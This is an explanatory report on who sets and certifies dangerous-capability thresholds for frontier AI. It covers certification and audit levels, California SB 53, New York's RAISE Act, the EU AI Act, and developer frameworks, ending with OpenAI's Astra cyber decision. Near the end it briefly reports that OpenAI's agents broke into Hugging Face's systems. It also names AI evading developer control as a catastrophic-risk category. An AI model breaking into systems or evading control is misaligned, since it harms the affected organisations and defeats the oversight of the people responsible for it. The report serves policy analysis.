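# Who should set and certify dangerous-capability thresholds for AI models, and what certification provides

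## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and what does it mean to certify one?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model should strengthen its safeguards, restrict it, withhold it or stop building it. The ability can be something the model does itself or helps a person do, such as planning the production of a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These thresholds apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set out their thresholds, the tests they run and the safeguards that follow in written policies known as frontier AI frameworks.

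*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes thresholds as "if-then" rules: if a model shows a certain ability, then certain precautions apply. These rules are meant to spare developers from guarding every model as if it were dangerous, which would waste money and lose useful abilities. For example, the same biological knowledge that can make a weapon easier to build can also speed up drug discovery. The rules are also meant to trigger precautions before there is evidence of harm, because by then it would be too late.

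Certification applies to a model or a company, not to the threshold itself. A person or an organisation signs a statement, for example that a model is below the threshold, or that the safeguards on a model above it are good enough. The value of that statement depends on how clearly the threshold is defined and what kind of threshold it is.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a 2023 United States executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, and outsiders can check it, but it measures danger only indirectly. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts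 in autumn 2024 and also ran a public consultation. Of the 45 consultation respondents, 25 called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said that compute thresholds go out of date quickly, partly because developers learn to get more capability from fewer operations. The experts broadly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous. Compute works better as a coverage threshold, used to decide which models and companies a law applies to. Lawmakers can also use revenue or spending for that purpose.

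A capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats (as reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by the research non-profit METR). This is much closer to the harm than a count of operations, and a developer can test for it before release. It is still a proxy, because two models with the same ability carry different risks if one sits behind strict access controls and anyone can download the other. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold as a level of ability together with adequate safeguards, and noted that other people mean the ability alone. Using the term for ability alone has the advantage of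 separating what a model can do from the safeguards its developer has added.

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator allows a model to add no more than 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. If the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in 1,000, it adds 10 expected deaths and passes. Such a threshold directly limits the harm people fear, but the added risk is hard to estimate. If experts put the increase anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected deaths added could be anywhere from 1 to 100, and nobody can tell whether the model passes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare and novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a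 broad range when a regulator needs a definite cutoff.

### Five decisions inside one threshold

"Setting a threshold" sounds like a single act, but it contains five decisions:

1. How much harm is too much?
2. What model ability would bring that harm about?
3. Which test measures the ability?
4. Has a given model crossed the line?
5. What follows if it has?

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons shows how different these are from one another.

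Setting a dangerous-capability threshold requires deciding how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. No experiment could show which figure is right. Somebody must also decide how likely such an event may become in exchange for what the model offers to medicine. Two people who agree on every fact about pathogens and AI can disagree about that without either being wrong, because it is a value judgment. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, also counts the acceptable level of risk among questions of societal values and democratic decision-making.

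The next decision needs a threat model, an account of the steps that lead from an AI model to a disaster. Analysts ask which step now stops most would-be attackers, and whether the model would get them past it. OpenAI focuses on novices, people with only a basic technical background, who could do with the model what they could not do with the tools available in 2021. Knowledge of biology and past attacks strongly informs this answer, but it also depends on choices about how much help counts as "meaningful" and which date to use for comparison. Other developers compare a new model with whatever is already on the market. The Forum warns that this allows "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk to the one before and none crosses the threshold.

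A capability threshold should be based on a limit on harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explicitly linked the two, and gave its framework 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework specifies that help to novices triggers safeguards, but not how many expected deaths that help represents.

Choosing the test is a much more technical matter. Developers use sets of biology questions and uplift trials, which compare how well novices perform a task with and without the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Whether high scores on such tests predict success in a real laboratory is an empirical question, though the evidence is hard to get.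 Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement among their experts that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds difficult to set and apply.

Whether a particular model has crossed the line is also largely a technical question. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI judged that its o1-preview model could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, which made it a "medium" risk under the rules at the time. The company wrote that its later deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Specialists with the same data should reach similar conclusions in most cases. "On the cusp" cases are harder because the data leave room for doubt, and someone has to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed danger. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. How wide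 to make it depends on how bad the harm would be, so the measurement still involves some of the value judgment about harm.

The last part of a threshold is the consequence of reaching it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development. Engineers can measure how often a safeguard stops a simulated attacker, but deciding whether that is sufficient again requires a judgment about how much harm is too much. Some experts would also set red lines, which are abilities that no safeguard could make acceptable.

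*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international risk management standard ISO 31000, under which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. A capability threshold without a stated limit on harm sets these criteria implicitly. Raman and colleagues observe that capability tests can carry a tolerance for risk that nobody has spelled out. A biologist or software tester may therefore be fully competent to certify the measurement but have no special standing to certify how much harm is acceptable.

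### Audits, certificates and licences

People use the terms for outside checks loosely, and developers can benefit from this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers workable definitions. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, for example that a company used a certain amount of compute. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

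A compliance audit of a frontier AI framework checks whether the developer did what its own framework requires. An adequacy assessment is wider and evaluates whether following the framework fully would keep risk acceptable. A company whose framework requires a weak biology test can still pass the compliance audit.

Certification is a formal, signed statement that a specified requirement is met, which other people are meant to rely on when making decisions. It may rest on a thorough audit, a brief one or none. A licence, by contrast, is a public authority's decision to permit something that would otherwise be unlawful. The two can be combined, as when a government licenses private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to assess developers or models.

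A certifier needs a requirement to certify against, and Brundage and colleagues stress that auditing depends on meaningful standards. If the law states the requirement only in a general word such as "adequate" or "acceptable", whoever applies it also decides what it requires. The certificate then combines a finding of fact with a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart.

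Accountants have long distinguished certificates by how much work supports them. For limited assurance, the practitioner mostly questions management and looks for figures that do not fit, then states a conclusion in negative form, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner tests the underlying evidence and the company's controls far more deeply, and gives a positive opinion that the statement is right in all material respects. That opinion provides a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

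The difference would matter a lot for a biological threshold. A reviewer who reads the developer's test report and interviews its staff could honestly write that nothing suggests the model helps novices build biological weapons. To write that the model does not help them, the reviewer would need to test it with its safeguards removed and look for ways the developer's tests might have missed something. The reviewer could issue either conclusion on the same letterhead, and the developer could publicize either in the same press release.

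Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, so by their account no audit available then could rule out such deception.

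### Four questions to ask of any certificate

A certificate should state a claim that somebody can check, such as "This model scored below the limit on these biology tests in March." The claim "This model is safe" depends on all five decisions without disclosing any of them. A certificate should also give a version and a date, because developers keep changing their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

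The person who signs a certificate may be an employee of the developer, an outside firm that the developer pays, or a public official, and each has different knowledge and different reasons to be lenient. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts rated 98 statements, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds received the second-strongest agreement. The experts preferred that accredited third parties verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (an average of 1.28 on a scale from −2 to 2), rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). These ratings are opinions about who should do the verification and don't show who does it well.

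Certifications can rest on different amounts of evidence. A signatory may have seen the model and the raw results and met the staff who produced them, or may have seen only a summary that the company wrote.

A signatory whose certification turns out to be wrong might lose money, a career or the right to sign again, or might lose nothing. Brundage and colleagues want a body with the power to revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. They also list, among the benefits of an audit, that it can document reasonable care in advance and supply evidence in court. That benefits the company, but it is different from safety. Substantive assurance is a well-founded increase in confidence that the certified thing is safe. Procedural cover is protection from blame or liability that comes from having followed the required steps, whether or not the judgment was sound. A certificate can provide both, or mostly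 procedural cover.

### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed within months. The idea became an international commitment at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later.

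*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains the text of these voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to assess whether its models had breached them. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to take input from their home governments "as appropriate", but each would set its own thresholds and judge for itself what is intolerable.

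At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with AI help in building biological and chemical weapons as a leading example, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. About twenty months later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) described the lack of widely agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent challenge.

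The companies moved faster on their side of the bargain. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. By then lawmakers had also adopted thresholds, and had left developers to write them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

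## What do the laws in force define, and what do they leave to developers?

The main laws on frontier AI are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three use numbers to decide which models and companies they cover, and the two American laws also put a figure on catastrophic harm. All three leave developers to write their own capability thresholds.

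Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out a way to meet those duties and includes a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk.

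| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by number** | | | |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Annual revenue | More than $500 million for the full duties | More than $500 million for the full duties | No test |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same figures as California | No figure |
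| **Left open** | | | |
| How likely the harm must be | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Same wording as California | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects |
| The model's part in the harm | "Materially contribute" | Same wording as California | Risk "specific to" the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Capability threshold | The developer's choice | The developer's choice | The developer's choice, in measurable tiers if it signs the Code |
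| Acceptable risk | No definition | No definition | Acceptance criteria that the developer writes |

### Numbers for coverage and harm

A developer can mostly tell from its accounts and training plans whether these laws cover it. SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer passes the compute threshold but its corporate group earned no more than $500 million in the previous year, it must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It does not need a frontier AI framework.

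A small company with a dangerous model can therefore avoid most of the law. Industry groups made that objection and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel convened by Newsom, also cautioned against tests based on company size. The committee defended the two tiers as a way to put the heavier duties on developers with more resources.

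The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and less decisive, because the Commission can also consider other evidence when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. The Working Group's report, which the Assembly committee quotes, gives the number of business users and the results of capability tests as examples. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that the compute threshold misses.

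SB 53's definition of harm has more parts. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
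- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk threshold needs both a size of harm and a probability, and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion set only the size. If one model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people by one in 1,000, and another raises it by one in a million, the law does not specify whether either increase is "material". It also does not specify how much help counts as a material contribution, such as whether it is enough for a model to assist with two of the ten difficult steps an attacker needs.

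The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. Because it covers only harm from a single incident, it also leaves out a campaign of ten attacks that each kill ten people, unless a court treats the campaign as one incident.

The statutory figure may also differ from the developer's own. SB 53 requires a frontier AI framework to address catastrophic risks as the law defines them, starting at 51 casualties, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands. A threshold designed around the larger figure could therefore miss risks that the law covers.

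### How a developer's own threshold becomes binding

Suppose a hypothetical California developer with $2 billion in revenue is about to train a model above the compute line. SB 53 requires it to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not specify where a developer should set its biological threshold. A developer might set it at the point where the model helps a biology graduate complete most of the steps in making a known pathogen, or at the point where the model enables a person with no training to start an epidemic, which would probably require a far more capable model. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

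The developer then publishes the framework on its website. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must explain each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

After training, the developer runs the tests in its framework and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It reviews the results and the adequacy of its safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. No official has to agree with its conclusion. By the time of release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. It also sends confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

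From then on, the state can enforce the developer's own framework against it. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces the penalty clause, under which a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

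This is a change from voluntary policies, because the Working Group had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue the hypothetical developer if it promises to put a tested filter on any model above its biological threshold and then releases such a model without the filter.

But if the developer had set the threshold a little higher, it could have released the same model without the filter and still complied with its framework. The danger to the public would have been the same.

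The developer can also move the threshold later. It must review its framework at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. A developer that finds its new model just above the threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why, though journalists and rival companies could see the change.

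The attorney general could make two arguments against a sham threshold. The penalty clause refers to a "compliant document", and a framework whose threshold no model could ever reach arguably does not describe a way of identifying dangerous capabilities. A company that calls such a threshold protective might also be making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so both arguments would work better against an absurd threshold than a merely weak one.

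The $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups nevertheless called it excessive for a paperwork error and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation.

### How "dangerous capabilities" entered and left SB 53

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have had developers submit annual certification reports to a new state division. The vetoed version would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", required third-party audits and created a Board of Frontier Models. "Unreasonable" is an open standard, like "material" in SB 53, but the board, a public body, would have helped to define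 it by issuing guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and setting the standards for auditors.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He then convened the Working Group, which published its final report in June 2025.

The 8 July draft of SB 53 contained a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis with the same title as the September one, lists four such capabilities: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading human control. Under the draft, a risk counted as catastrophic only if it involved one of them. The draft required developers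 to describe their testing procedures and safeguards, but not to state a threshold.

The committee thought this was insufficient. It noted that developers already used thresholds in their own reports. Google had disclosed that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had repeated its "on the cusp" warning about biological threats in April 2025. The committee argued that if developers published such thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports.

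In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, agreed to amendments that would have required developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, explain how they would measure them and state what they would do when a model reached each one. The first time a model crossed a threshold, the developer would have had to report it to the attorney general as a critical safety incident. The amendments also cut the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

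The same amendments added annual independent audits from 2030, a delay that would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but the auditor would have reported only whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The second question was a useful check on vague drafting. The auditor would not have assessed whether the protocol was adequate.

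Industry groups objected to the definitions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that "catastrophic risk" was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped. They also pointed out that existing software could "assist in a cyberattack", so this part of the definition was not specific to advanced AI.

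By 5 September, the bill had lost most of the July additions. It no longer defined dangerous capabilities separately, and instead included a revised version of the list in the definition of catastrophic risk. It also dropped audits and the duty to report the first crossing of a threshold. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors, including outside testers who might see a developer ignore its own threshold, lost their whistleblower protection. The committee attributed the narrowing to opposition concerns.

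The change in wording also affected what the law covers. If a criminal used a model to plan a cyberattack, directed the attack throughout, and caused $2 billion in damage, the July definition would cover it because the model assisted. The final definition requires a cyberattack to have "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it would probably exclude the same attack. The final law still includes capability thresholds, but only as one of the subjects a developer must describe in its framework.

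### New York's rewritten Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it on 19 December, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one. Summaries of the 2025 text are therefore poor guides to the law that will take effect in January 2027.

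New York's new article largely follows California's law. The original version covered models with more than $100 million in computing costs and more than 10^26 operations, but the final version uses California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California. Companies that only use or license other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

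The earlier text of the RAISE Act also left a standard open, requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum considered this narrower than California's approach. The earlier text also set much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the new cap as $1 million per violation. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

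New York left some room to add detail later. The codified text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority. Rules could make the disclosure duty more specific, even if developers continue to choose their own thresholds.

### Why legislators left the standards open

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, but a test written into a statute stays until the legislature replaces it. Suppose a 2025 law had set the biological threshold at a score of 80 per cent on a particular set of questions. If every new model reached that score within a year, the law would impose costly safeguards on all of them, whether or not they could help anyone in a laboratory. Developers could also train a model to do badly on those questions while it remained dangerous in other ways.

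The Working Group advised policymakers to allow changes to the metrics as well as the numbers. Newsom's veto message similarly called for regulation that keeps pace with the technology. The trade groups applied the argument to company frameworks, writing that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard named in its published protocol if a better one becomes available.

Legislators also had no agreed test to adopt. Commenters on the Working Group's draft report described a lack of evaluation standards and an immature market for outside evaluators. A legislature that chose one test would have given it more authority than the science supported.

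Another reason was that a bill based on disclosure had a better chance of becoming law after the veto of SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Supporters of the July draft told legislators that its demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. That made the bill easier to accept but also meant the law would mostly preserve existing practice.

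The scientific arguments justify leaving a fixed test out of the statute, but they don't justify having the developer choose the test instead of a regulator, who could also update it as the evidence changed. California's July draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, possibly based on model capabilities. The trade groups argued that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom the law covers. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year from 2027.

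### The problem of a weak threshold

Under SB 53, a developer can lawfully set a weak threshold, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, because the attorney general can enforce a commitment to stop at a precise test score much more easily than a commitment to "consider appropriate mitigations". The proposed audits would have exposed some of this vagueness, since auditors would have had to report passages that were too unclear to check.

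Supporters of the law expect publicity to limit the problem. Researchers can compare frameworks, customers can avoid a company with low standards, and employees can point to the published text when managers ignore it. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That is a good argument for requiring all developers to disclose, but disclosure is a less convincing protection against weak thresholds. Outsiders can show that a threshold is too high only if it is clearly defined and they have access to the model and enough expertise. Redactions can make this harder, and customers may not care about a risk that falls mainly on other people.

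A stronger remedy would have someone other than the developer judge whether the threshold is good enough. California's SB 813, for example, would involve licensed private verifiers. The EU gives the Commission part of that role.

### What the Commission can do in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, whatever they have promised, to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act describes systemic risk as a significant impact on the EU market, caused by the model's reach or by actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than California's, and "adequate" and "significant" are also open to interpretation.

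The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also write acceptance criteria for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed. For these four risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must allow a safety margin and must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable.

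Under these requirements, a signatory cannot define a tier so loosely that no test could show whether a model had reached it, and it must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. But it sets no maximum probability of a biological attack and no required score on a biology test, so two signatories could set their tiers at different levels and both argue that they had followed the Code.

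Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission another way of meeting them.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require measures to reduce a systemic risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

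The Commission can use these powers against a weak threshold. If a developer followed its own biological tier but the Commission's evaluation showed that the model gave novices serious help, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed to mitigate the risk as the Act requires. California's attorney general would first have to find a breach of the framework, a false statement or some other violation of the disclosure rules. The Commission's advantage depends on having staff who can run such an evaluation and being willing to challenge a large company over a word that is open to interpretation.

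The EU has had its enforcement powers for two months, which is too short for a disputed case to go through an evaluation, a fine and a review by the EU's courts, so developers still have no ruling on what counts as an acceptable systemic risk. In New York, penalties cannot begin before 2027. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, but the state's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027. Those reports will combine and anonymise the information, so they will not identify the developers involved.

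## How do developers set thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), which calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

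| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | CB-1: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. CB-2: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering itself | It gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
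| **Cyber** | No threshold | High: it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| **AI research** | AI progress at "double the rate", probably because of automation, or a model that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation of AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any team working on AI |

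Nearly all of these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and none is defined by a test score. The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Suppose a model can break into moderately defended company networks on its own, and its developer offers it only to a few hundred vetted security teams. The model would reach OpenAI's High level, but Google DeepMind might conclude that expected harm had hardly risen. Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply. It wrote in 2025 that the right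 threshold was "not clear at present" and dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability.

The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do at each threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry be able to withstand well-funded attackers, with security strong enough to stop most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

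### Who recommends, decides and overrules

At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. They also had the final decision under earlier versions of the policy.

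The second officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the policy by approving development and release decisions, interpreting unclear passages, checking that the work has enough resources and receiving reports of breaches. A chief executive also has to think about revenue and competitors, so it helps to have a colleague with a narrower duty. If both must agree, the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement and doesn't specify who the officer reports to. Both work for the same company and read the same report, which limits how many errors a second reviewer can catch.

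The two officers also propose changes to the policy, so the people who apply a threshold help to revise it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help to choose its directors.

For an ordinary Risk Report, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The trust can also ask for an outside review. Outside reviewers normally receive the report after the officers have approved it. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

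About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic describes the review as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it does not assess whether those procedures are adequate.

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. Its advice goes to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership here means the chief executive or someone they choose. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils rather than a named officer. Most of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* did not make clear who made the final decision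 or held a veto.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion. The finding mattered immediately because the Critical level requires safeguards during development.

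By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. The title refers to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

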